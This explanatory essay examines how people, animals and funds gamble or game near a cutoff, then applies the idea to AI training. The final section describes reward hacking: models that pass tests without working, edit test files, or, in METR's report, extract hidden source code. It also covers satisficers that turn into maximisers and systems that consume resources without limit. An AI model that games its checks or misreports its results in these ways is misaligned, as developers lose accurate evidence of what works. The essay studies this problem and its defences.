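Governments have more opportunity to influence recorded inflation. Suppose petrol makes up 4 per cent of the price index, and the finance minister cuts fuel duty so that pump prices fall by 10 per cent. Recorded inflation is then 0.4 points lower for a year, which could bring it down from 3.3 per cent to 2.9 and mean the governor doesn't have to write a letter. Drivers do pay less, so this is not manipulation, but the underlying rise in prices continues and the effect disappears after 12 months. The motive is hard to prove because a minister might cut the duty simply to help drivers.

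Governments can also put pressure on the statisticians. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles America's consumer price index, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures that he claimed, without evidence, were rigged. Keeping inflation figures out of the central bank's control therefore protects them only as long as the government also leaves the statisticians alone.

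### What forecasts cannot reveal

Neither Ehrmann nor Grosse-Steffen set out to measure gaming, and forecasts would be a poor way to do it because forecasters try to predict the official figure. If a statistics office understated inflation by half a point every month, forecasters who expected this to continue would include it in their predictions, which could still look well anchored.

The studies comparing points and ranges also leave out open-ended targets, which would reward a central bank for pushing inflation ever lower. No central bank has such a target, because falling prices do damage too. Even a point target with no tolerance band requires the bank to stop at 2 per cent, so these studies compare different ways of defining when inflation is low enough.

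A researcher looking for gaming could check whether official inflation matches inflation calculated from prices on shops' websites, as Cavallo did for Latin America, whether governments cut fuel duty more often when inflation is just above the edge of a band, and whether monthly figures cluster just inside that edge. About 3,600 of the monthly observations in Ehrmann's data come from countries with a band or a range. But inflation changes slowly from month to month, so 12 monthly figures from a country that spent a year at 2.9 per cent would give little more information than one.

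## Behaviour below the cutoff: taking risks to reach it

A central bank with a target range has a reason to aim for the middle, because its forecasts are never exact and the middle leaves room for error on each side. Someone who expects to miss a cutoff may instead want to make her result less predictable, because the result she expects is a failure.

Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60. A student who revises the whole syllabus lightly expects 50 marks, give or take 5. If she instead revises a few topics thoroughly and hopes they come up, she still expects 50, but give or take 20. This raises her chance of passing from 2 to 31 per cent, so it is the better choice if she cares only about passing.

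A student who needs 60 marks to pass gains nothing from marks above 60, but she still wants the largest possible chance of passing. *Hidden maximisation* means pursuing a good-enough target by maximising the chance of meeting it.

### The chance of passing

If results follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of reaching a cutoff T is

chance of passing = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

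where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The fraction is the number of standard deviations between the expected result and the cutoff. For the student it is 10/5, or 2, if she revises everything, and 10/20, or a half, if she gambles.

| Expected mark | Chance of reaching 60 with a spread of 5 | With a spread of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Almost none | 7% |
| 50 | 2% | 31% |
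| 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 98% | 69% |

A student who expects 70 should avoid the gamble that helps the student who expects 50. In the earlier model, people far below a cutoff gave up because reaching it took too much effort. Gambling may take no extra effort, so even a student who expects 30 has a reason to try it.

Gambling could still improve the student's chance of passing even if it lowered her average. If revising only a few topics cut her expected mark from 50 to 40, her chance of passing would be 16 per cent, seven times her chance if she revised everything. A student who earned a pound for every mark would lose 10 pounds on average by doing the same. No audit would detect this kind of gaming, because every mark is genuine.

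The same motive leads people above the cutoff to build too large a safety margin. Suppose the pass mark is 60, and a pass is worth 1,000 pounds to a student who expects 70 marks with a spread of 5. Raising her expected mark to 71 increases her chance of passing by about 0.9 percentage points, which is worth 9 pounds, while going from 75 to 76 is worth only about 70 pence. She will stop revising when the next mark is no longer worth the effort. If extra marks took no effort, she would never have a reason to stop, because her chance of passing never quite reaches 100 per cent.

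### One large bet or many small ones

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied how to gamble when all that matters is reaching a goal. Suppose a player has 50 pounds and needs 100. She can bet any amount she has on a game that doubles her stake 49 per cent of the time. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* summarises their result that a player does best with *bold play* when the odds are against her. Bold play means staking all her money or just enough to reach the goal, whichever is less.

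Here bold play is a single bet of 50 pounds, which succeeds 49 per cent of the time. If she bets 1 pound at a time until she has 100 pounds or nothing, her chance is

1 / (1 + (0.51/0.49)⁵⁰) = about 12 per cent

She would make about 1,900 of these small bets on average, losing an average of 2 pence on each, or about 38 pounds in all. With the single large bet she loses 1 pound on average.

| Stake on each bet | Chance of reaching 100 pounds if she wins 49% of bets | If she wins 51% of bets |
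|---|---|---|
| 50 pounds | 49% | 51% |
| 10 pounds | 45% | 55% |
| 1 pound | 12% | 88% |

Ross showed that when the odds favour a gambler, her best strategy is to bet as little as possible each time. Someone below a cutoff therefore has a reason to gamble only if steady work is unlikely to get her there in time. A student who is ten marks short in January and learns a little every week should keep going to lessons, but if she is still that far short the night before the exam, she should guess which topics will come up.

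An institution can limit this by capping the size of any one bet. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, explain that when the goal is an exact multiple of the limit, the player should still bet as boldly as the limit allows. With a limit of 1 pound, her best chance of reaching the goal is the 12 per cent in the table. The limit has to be small compared with the goal, because a limit of 10 pounds still leaves her a 45 per cent chance.

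### Fund managers who are behind at midyear

Managers of mutual funds, which invest savers' pooled money, face something like a cutoff every December. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that new money tends to go to the funds with the best results in a calendar year. It cites Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison's 1997 study among the evidence that the inflow rises more and more steeply towards the top of the rankings. Managers usually earn a percentage of the money they manage, so one who is 70th out of 100 in July could gain a lot by climbing to 5th and lose little by falling to 90th.

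In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds behind at midyear increased the volatility of their returns over the rest of the year more than funds ahead at midyear. Chevalier and Ellison also concluded that managers who were behind took more risk later in the year.

Later studies disagreed, and Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, traces the disagreement to the way researchers sorted the funds. If share prices rise from January to June, funds that happen to hold unusually cautious portfolios in those months fall behind. If they return to their normal risk in July, they seem to be gambling to catch up, even though their managers have not reacted to the rankings. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that managers who were behind increased their risk.

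Theory is less settled than the student's example suggests, because each manager's best choice depends on what the others do. *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* models managers who cannot bet on falling prices, and finds that the leaders choose more volatile portfolios than those behind them. It argues that researchers were wrong to treat this pattern as evidence against a tournament. But if a tournament can lead either the leaders or those behind them to take more risk, data on volatility alone cannot confirm one.

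The fund evidence applies only partly to good-enough targets, because nobody has told the managers that 5th place is enough, and finishing 4th is probably better for them than 5th. The evidence does suggest that professionals take more risk with other people's money when a high result brings a large reward and a low one only a small penalty.

### Lying about a near miss

The false reports that Jensen cites came from a word game. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds to make words from seven letters. They told one group to do their best and gave a second group a goal of nine words a round, which only about one in ten people had reached in a pilot. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it.

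The students then checked their own words against a dictionary and reported, for each round, whether they had made nine. They put their workbooks and their answers in separate sealed boxes while the experimenters were out of the room, so they had good reason to think that nobody could compare the two. But each student's final round used a unique set of letters, which let the researchers match workbooks to answers without learning anyone's name.

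| Group | Students who falsely claimed nine words at least once | False claims in rounds with exactly eight words |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 4 of 27 |
| Goal only | 22.7% | 10 of 29 |
| Goal and money | 30.2% | 16 of 33 |

Some of these claims could be careless counting. Students without a goal understated their results about as often as they overstated them, as careless people would, but students with a goal mostly overstated theirs. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not statistically significant, and the percentages Jensen quotes are based on the small numbers in the last column.

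Students who lied mostly did so when they were close to the goal. Students with a goal who lied in some rounds and admitted missing it in others averaged 7.46 words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in the rounds they reported honestly.

Someone who cared only about the money would have claimed all seven rounds, because lying carried no penalty and seemed safe. The paid students met the goal in 24 per cent of rounds and claimed it in 33 per cent. Only one student took more money than he or she had claimed. Most people in the experiment were therefore not secretly maximising their pay. A lie about one word seems to have troubled them less than a lie about four, which resembles the earlier model, where each extra unit of gaming cost more than the last.

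### Marathon runners and round numbers

Some cutoffs are not set by any institution. For *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2014), Allen, Dechow and colleagues collected 9.5 million marathon finishing times. In the last minute before four hours, 92,970 runners finished, compared with 71,682 in the minute after. At three hours the difference was 51 per cent. Pacemakers do not explain the pattern, since it also appears in races with fewer than 200 finishers. Boston Marathon qualifying times do not explain it either, because it remains among runners for whom the round number was not a qualifying time.

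Most large races record times with an electronic chip, so runners cannot adjust their times and must run faster to reach a target. Most runners slow down at the end, although about a quarter speed up. On average, runners on course to finish within a few minutes of four hours ran the last 2.2 kilometres 6 to 8 per cent more slowly than the first 40, while those on course to finish 5 to 15 minutes before or after four hours slowed by about 8 to 11 per cent.

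Runners ahead of four-hour pace therefore eased off about as much as those who could no longer break four hours. They did not keep increasing their margin, as a hidden maximiser with energy to spare would. More runners finished in the minute ending at 3 hours 59 than in any other, which suggests that many wanted a margin of only about a minute.

Like Simon's house seller, some runners also lowered their goal when things went badly. Allen and colleagues looked at runners who were on course at halfway to beat a round number by at least 15 minutes but then faded. Their finishing times still bunched just before the slower round number.

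A runner could gamble by starting faster than she can sustain, but Allen and colleagues' model leaves out risk. Their results provide evidence that a cutoff makes people near it try harder, but little evidence about whether people gamble to reach it.

### Birds that must last the night

Biologists have tested the probability formula on animals. A small bird in winter cannot feed after dark, so it needs a certain reserve of energy by dusk. Under the *energy budget rule*, its choice of feeder depends on whether it expects to reach that reserve. Suppose it needs 60 units, has 20 and gains 5 an hour on average. With six hours of light left, it expects to reach only 50, so a feeder with an unpredictable supply gives it the best chance of surviving. With ten hours left, it expects to reach 70 and should choose a feeder that always gives the same amount.

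The first experiment seemed to support it. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, Caraco and colleagues offered birds called yellow-eyed juncos a steady feeder and a variable one with the same average. The juncos preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it.

Later results have mostly not supported the prediction. Houston and Rosenström's *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (2023) found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, hungry or thirsty mice avoided the risky option more than well-fed mice did, the reverse of the prediction. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable food when the next patch was close, but when it was far away they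 were indifferent instead of preferring variable food as predicted.

The order of the animals' choices is also evidence against the rule. An animal that gambles because it is short of energy should keep gambling after a loss, because the loss leaves it even shorter. But monkeys and people often switch to the safe option after a bad outcome. They may be following a simple habit or still learning what each option yields. An experimenter may also misjudge what an animal evolved to expect, since a mouse that is hungry in a laboratory may not be in danger of starving.

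Some psychologists describe this kind of risk-taking as satisficing, because the animal is trying to meet a need. Houston and Rosenström disagree because, in the simplest models, the bird is satisfied with any reserve above 60 units but maximises its chance of getting there. They add that the cutoff becomes less sharp when the bird must survive many nights, because finishing today with 61 units leaves it at risk tomorrow.

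A second cutoff can change the best choice again. Suppose a bird expects to have 70 units and needs 60 to survive and 80 to breed as well. Survival alone is worth 5 to it, and survival with breeding is worth 7.

| Feeder | Possible results, equally likely | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 70 | 5 |
| Somewhat variable | 60 or 80 | 6 |
| Very variable | 40 or 100 | 3.5 |

The somewhat variable feeder is best, and rufous hummingbirds did prefer an intermediate option in one experiment. A fund manager whose company would dismiss her for a terrible year is in a similar position. She has reason to take some risk to reach the top, but also to avoid taking too much.

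### Gambling to avoid a loss

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *prospect theory* (1979) also predicts gambling below a target, but for a different reason. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further loss hurts less than the one before. If a student's reference point is 60 marks, she sees 50 as a loss of 10. She may prefer an even chance of 60 or 40 to a certain 50, because a loss of 20 would hurt her less than twice as much as a loss of 10.

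Two choices can distinguish between the explanations. In a simple version of the theory, the pain of a loss grows with its square root.

| Choice | Someone who cares only about passing | Someone with the pain rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 marks short, offered a coin toss to gain or lose 5 | Indifferent, since she fails either way | Takes it (average pain 4.44 instead of 4.47) |
| 2 marks short, offered a one in three chance to gain 2, otherwise lose 10 | Takes it, since she would otherwise fail | Refuses it (average pain 2.31 instead of 1.41) |

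The person with the pain rule takes gambles even when they cannot help her pass, and turns down a bad gamble that could. Houston and Rosenström therefore reject the claim that the energy budget rule justifies prospect theory. The energy budget rule makes sense for a bird that will die below 60 units, while prospect theory describes people who take risks even when crossing the reference point has no consequence.

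Marathon times cannot distinguish the two motives. Allen and colleagues show that runners would bunch at a four-hour goal if satisfaction jumped there, if each minute mattered more to runners short of the goal than to those who had beaten it, or if extra minutes mattered less and less beyond the goal. The first possibility, a notch in the runner's own preferences, matches a person who cares about the probability of reaching the goal. The other two come from prospect theory.

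### When people stop at enough

People can most easily stop trying for more once they know the result. A student who has 60 marks on a finished paper can no longer improve it, and Simon's seller can see the offer. Hidden maximisation requires uncertainty about the result, so a bus depot that gets a running count of punctual journeys has less reason to build a large margin than one that learns its total only in January.

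They also stop when more certainty is not worth the trouble, as the runners with ten minutes to spare seem to have done. A second chance also makes extra certainty less valuable. A learner driver who can retake the theory test next week will do less to raise her chance of passing from 98 to 99 per cent than one who would lose a job by failing. But when nobody counts the extra attempts, as with the researcher's repeated analyses, they make it easier to maximise the chance of a pass.

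Researchers disagree about whether people stop work once they reach a target. Colin Camerer and colleagues argued in 1997 that taxi drivers aim for a daily income and go home once they have earned it, so they work less on days when fares are good. Henry Farber later disputed this, while two more recent studies supported it. According to Allen and colleagues, the main difficulty is that researchers cannot see a driver's target, which may vary between drivers and from day to day.

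### Testing for hidden maximisation

Results alone cannot show whether someone gambled. If 100 students who expect 50 marks all gamble, about 31 will pass and look as if they had worked hard, and the rest will fail and look as if they had not. Researchers testing for gambling therefore have to record the choices people make before they know the result.

An experimenter could avoid the sorting problem in the fund studies by giving people a starting score of 50 or 70 at random. Everyone would then choose between a spread of 5 and a spread of 20, knowing the exact odds. Half would be offered a prize for reaching 60, and the rest would earn money for every mark. If offered the prize, people who maximise their chance of reaching the cutoff would choose the wide spread at 50 and the narrow one at 70. People who earned money for every mark would have no reason to switch, although cautious people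 might always prefer the narrow spread. The choices should include the coin toss for someone 20 marks short, because without it prospect theory could explain the same switch. *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making* (Korn and Bach, 2015) similarly tests the prediction that people maximise their chance of avoiding starvation against rival predictions.

The other half of the claim is that hidden maximisers over-insure. An experimenter could test this by offering to sell people who have a 98 per cent chance of winning 100 pounds an increase to 99.9 per cent. The increase is worth 1.90 pounds in expected winnings. A hidden maximiser would pay up to that amount, while someone satisfied with 98 per cent would refuse even at 10 pence. Offering the increase for free would show whether someone who refused to pay was satisfied with 98 per cent or only found the increase too expensive.

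## What this implies for AI systems built to stop at good enough

Marathon runners ahead of four-hour pace ease off because running hurts. Some AI researchers want to build systems that also stop short of their best, by rewarding them for reaching a set level instead of for scoring as high as possible.

Developers train many AI systems by *reinforcement learning*. The system attempts a task many times, a program or another AI model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is a measure, like a recorded waiting time. A developer who wants a working program usually scores it by running tests, and a program can pass the tests without really working. AI researchers call this kind of gaming *reward hacking*.

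### Ways to reward enough

The simplest version of the proposal puts a ceiling on the score, while others change how the system chooses. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that finds plans whose expected result falls within an acceptable range, then picks one by other criteria, such as safety. A warehouse robot might aim to pack between 95 and 105 boxes a day and choose the plan that disturbs the warehouse least. A plan with an even chance of packing no boxes or 200 also has an expected result of 100, so the safety criteria have to rule it out. An older design, the *quantilizer*, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of ordinary actions. If it chooses among the best 100 of 1,000 ordinary plans, it has a 1 per cent chance of picking the highest-scoring one, which may score well only because it exploits a flaw.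 SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximising agents, hopes such agents will be safer and perhaps more predictable.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving a reward-seeking system nearly all the reward it could get, as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers. Suppose a coding system that works honestly passes its tests half the time. If it cheats, it always passes, but its developers catch it one time in ten and give it nothing. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, honest work earns 0.5 on average and cheating earns 0.9. Suppose the developers instead give 0.95 for every task on which they do not catch it cheating, and another 0.05 for a pass. Honest work then earns 0.975 on average, while cheating still earns 0.9. The developers would then need to catch only one cheat in 40 to remove the advantage of cheating.

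This is closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage than to a pass mark, and it has a similar weakness. Because the system gains so little by passing, it may give up after its code fails a few times. Redwood Research thinks some extra training might fix this, but the training might also teach the system to care about the last 0.05 as much as it once cared about the whole reward. Satisfying a system's wish for high scores also leaves any more ambitious wish in place, and Redwood Research does not expect the method to restrain systems vastly more powerful than people. The scheme is still a proposal. When its author offered Claude Opus 4.6 charity donations to find out what it wanted, the model mostly denied having preferences of this kind.

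Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, so that they would choose a certain 40 dollars over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. A system with goals its developers did not intend might then prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. A cutoff can reverse this choice. A system that needs 50 dollars to meet its target fails with the certain 40, so it should take the gamble, like the student who revises only a few topics. Rewards that level off gradually avoid this because no single value separates success from failure.

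### Satisficers that become maximisers

The best-known objection to satisficing systems is Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong considers a system whose target is an expected total of 9 paperclips. Once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten, it is content. It neither makes more paperclips nor keeps counting the ones it has. But if it has not yet reached the target, the easiest way to do so may be to rewrite itself as a maximiser, because

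expected paperclips with a maximiser ≥ expected paperclips with a satisficer

A system that can change its own code may find this much simpler than working out a complicated strategy for itself.

A reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of Sally, a game show contestant who is content with an expected total of 9 paperclips. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. After winning she would take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2, or 8.5, which misses her target. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for the 10, and her expected total will be (8 + 10)/2, or 9.

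Other readers replied that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target gains nothing by rewriting itself. Armstrong answered that it would lose nothing either, so its behaviour depends on how it chooses between equally acceptable options. The aspiration-based agent's safety criteria are one way to make that choice. The satisficer could also build a separate maximising machine to make its paperclips, and the machine might carry on after the satisficer had enough.

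Another reader suggested capping the number of paperclips the system values instead of the expected total. A one in a million chance of ten million paperclips has an expected total of 10, so it would satisfy Armstrong's system. A system that values no paperclips beyond the ninth would refuse that gamble and take a certain nine. This capped system has no reason to become an ordinary maximiser, but it already maximises its chance of having nine.

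### Counting the paperclips again

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes his example of hidden maximisation. A system whose only goal is ten paperclips always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping, so it could use up enormous resources.

Whether it would do so depends on what checking costs. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure, and each recount halves the remaining doubt. The first recount adds half a percentage point to its confidence, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. If a recount costs 0.1 per cent of what success is worth, the system stops after three. If the cost is a thousand times smaller, it stops after 13. Even a tiny cost ends the counting quickly, provided each recount works this well and the cost lowers the system's own reward. If other people pay for the electricity and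 the bill doesn't affect the system's reward, it has no reason to stop.

A deadline also helps, because if the ten paperclips have to exist by noon, nothing the system does after noon can change whether it succeeded. It may still use a lot of resources before then.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a system with many goals will want everything if even one of them can never be fully satisfied. A person with enough oxygen does not stockpile more, but she may still want to improve the world without limit. Even a system whose only goal was to paint one car red could use more and more resources to make sure it was red and to stop anyone from repainting it. Another page, *Can we just make it lazy?*, adds that companies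 have little commercial reason to build systems that stop early.

Their argument applies best to a very powerful system, which gives up almost nothing to get extra resources. It is weaker for a system that people can switch off, because grabbing resources would put all its other goals at risk. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* gives a deeper reason, which is that pushing in one direction is simpler and more stable for a planner than pushing a little and stopping. It describes their analogies as simplifications of this reason, which the training experiments with today's models do not test.

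### When gaming costs almost nothing

In the earlier model, γ measures how hard gaming is relative to real work. For software that can produce a thousand false entries as easily as one, γ may be close to zero unless someone checks the entries.

Under an open-ended rate *b*, gaming is b/γ, which grows without limit as γ falls. Under a cutoff, someone who is short by *d* games by d/(1 + γ), which is never more than *d*. The table replaces the 21 people with 21 systems of the same abilities and compares a rate of 1 per unit with a prize of 2 for reaching 10.

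| Cost of gaming (γ) | Open-ended: effort | Open-ended: gaming | Cutoff: effort | Cutoff: gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 210 | 1.9 | 19.1 |
| 0.01 | 21 | 2,100 | 0.5 | 54.5 |
| 0.001 | 21 | 21,000 | 0.05 | 54.9 |

When γ is 0.01, all ten systems below the cutoff try for the prize, because closing even a gap of 10 takes almost no effort. Their total gaming cannot exceed 55, the sum of their gaps, but nearly all of their gain comes from gaming rather than real work.

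How much the cap helps therefore depends on the harm. If a system raises the number of visitors to a website by creating fake accounts, 55 fake accounts do much less damage than 21,000. If a developer wants a working program, a single forged pass leaves her without one, so the cap does not help her. The model also makes the open-ended rate look better than it should, because it lets systems do both kinds of work at once. A system with limited running time would have to choose between them, and would spend most of that time on gaming.

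A system that can already reach the level honestly has a gap of zero and no reason to game. This is an argument for setting the level within reach, which a simple model of a satisficing learner also supports. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a rule that scores each option as

share of past tries × (average reward − satisfaction level)

and then picks the option with the highest score. Suppose option A has paid 0.6 on average and took up 80 per cent of the tries, while B has paid 0.4. With a level of 0.5, A scores 0.08 and B scores −0.02, so the learner stays with A. With a level of 0.9, A scores −0.24 and B −0.10, so it switches to the worse option because it has tried it less. The paper finds that such a learner never settles if the level is too high. If one of the options is a loophole in the scoring, a learner that keeps searching is more likely to find it.

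### Pass/fail and graded rewards on the same task

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards for training the same language models on the same programming problems. One reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and the other is the share of tests it passes. The comparison covers four settings, with three models and two training algorithms.

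On new problems, a single attempt succeeded about equally often under both rewards in three of the four settings. In the fourth, pass/fail training did better, with 46.4 per cent against 44.2 per cent. With 16 attempts per problem, pass/fail training did better in all four settings, by about 2 percentage points.

Graded reward didn't have the advantage it should have had on hard problems, because the share of tests passed turned out to be a poor guide to how close a program was to a full solution. One program multiplied enormous numbers by brute force and passed 84 per cent of the tests before running out of time, while a program that needed only a small correction could fail every test. Graded reward should have helped when all 16 practice attempts fail, because the pass/fail reward is then 0 for each and the algorithm learns nothing, much as people far below a cutoff give up.

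Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which every practice attempt had failed, using another AI model to classify the failures. On 318 of them, some attempts were nearly right and others were dead ends, such as programs fitted to the particular tests. The best-scoring dead end beat the best-scoring near miss on 116 of these. Graded reward can therefore favour gaming, but the dead ends also included slow programs, which may be honest attempts. The study measured how many problems the models solved, and a program that passed every test by cheating would have earned full reward under either rule.

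Partial credit also creates loopholes. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that earn credit for each step of a solution often repeat early steps to collect more credit. In one scheme the paper describes, a model loses 0.3 if it repeats itself without reaching the right answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to use pass/fail rewards when a model already succeeds sometimes, and graded rewards with checks against gaming when it never succeeds. It also recommends testing any reward on good, bad and nearly right examples before training.

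The best evidence for a ceiling comes from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), in which Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model to write answers that a second model, the *reward model*, would score highly. The reward model had learned from people's preferences, so its score was a fallible measure of answer quality. A third model then compared the answers with those the language model gave before this training. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no change.

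| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The score itself, with no limit | 0.1% |
| The score, held within a band around its recent average | 0.0% |
| The score, rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest so far to 1 for the highest | 67.0% |
| A curve that rises quickly, then levels off | 70.8% |

With no limit, the score kept rising while the answers got worse and more than doubled in length. The band failed too, probably because its upper edge moved up as the scores did, much as Soviet planners raised a factory's target after a good year. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the score reduced the gaming, and a lower ceiling reduced it further. Fu and colleagues also tried a curve that stayed low and then rose abruptly, which is close to a pass mark. With this curve, the model learned more slowly at first and gamed the score later in training.

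These results favour a gradual ceiling over a sudden cutoff, but they give less support to stopping at good enough. The rescaled score rewarded every improvement up to the best score so far, and it did nearly as well as the curve. Fu and colleagues think that very large rewards disrupt the part of the training algorithm that predicts future reward, so some of the benefit may come from keeping the numbers small. The curve helped less with an algorithm that lacks this part. Averaging several reward models also raised the win rate, to 60.7 per cent, without any ceiling.

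Neither study counted how often a model cheated under each rule. A researcher could do this by training two copies of a model on tasks with a known loophole, giving one copy pass/fail reward and the other graded reward, and recording how often each copy used the loophole.

### What carries over from people

The evidence that people secretly maximise their chance of reaching a cutoff is mixed, and most of the word-game players and marathon runners seem not to have done so. People seem to stop because effort is tiring, lying bothers them, and they want to do other things. An AI system may have none of these reasons, so human behaviour is weak evidence that it will stop at good enough. Language models may be a partial exception, since Redwood Research suggests they could have learned something like human laziness from their training text.

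The problem of repeated attempts applies more directly to AI systems, because the chance of a lucky pass depends on the number of tries, not on who makes them. In each training run by Li and colleagues, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems at each of 768 steps, a total of 786,432 programs. A shortcut that appears once in 100,000 programs would turn up about eight times, and each time the algorithm would make it a little more likely. Gaming can therefore develop without anyone intending it, and neither a pass mark nor a ceiling limits the number of tries.

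The finding about control of the record has the strongest human evidence, since cheating on the New York exams and the Chinese air monitors fell sharply once outsiders kept the record. It also does not depend on motives peculiar to humans. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming tasks for studying reward hacking, the system can open and edit the files that test its work. The researchers hold back a random 30 per cent of the tests, up to ten, without telling the system, so a program that has only memorised the answers to the visible tests will fail the hidden ones. In *FrogNano* (2026), the grading program discards any changes a coding system has made to the test files and uses its own copies. Weakening a test therefore does not raise the score, and the researchers record it as an attempt that could not have worked.

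Hiding a test does not always prevent gaming. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the length of task it completes half the time, measured by the time skilled people need. METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

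| How METR treated the cheating | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures reliable. Its tasks are pass or fail, so the results show that a system can game pass/fail tests, but not that the pass/fail format caused the gaming. METR had no graded version of the tasks for comparison, and it thinks prompts and the wording of instructions also affect how often models cheat.

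The pile-ups and the word game suggest that people game most near a cutoff, partly because they find small lies easier than large ones. If nothing deters an AI system from gaming, it could disguise a result far below the cutoff as easily as a near miss. Checking only the borderline cases, as the council does with its bus depots, would then be a poor defence, because a machine might risk no more by claiming 920 punctual journeys than by claiming 900, whereas the depot manager would.

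Moving the cutoff could cause a different problem. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) argues that software agents should have to answer for poor results, but not for results that just fall short of the best, and that the standard may need to change as people learn what the agents can do. If a good result today leads to a harder standard tomorrow, a system that takes future rewards into account has the same reason to hold back as the Soviet manager, but a system rewarded only for the current task does not.
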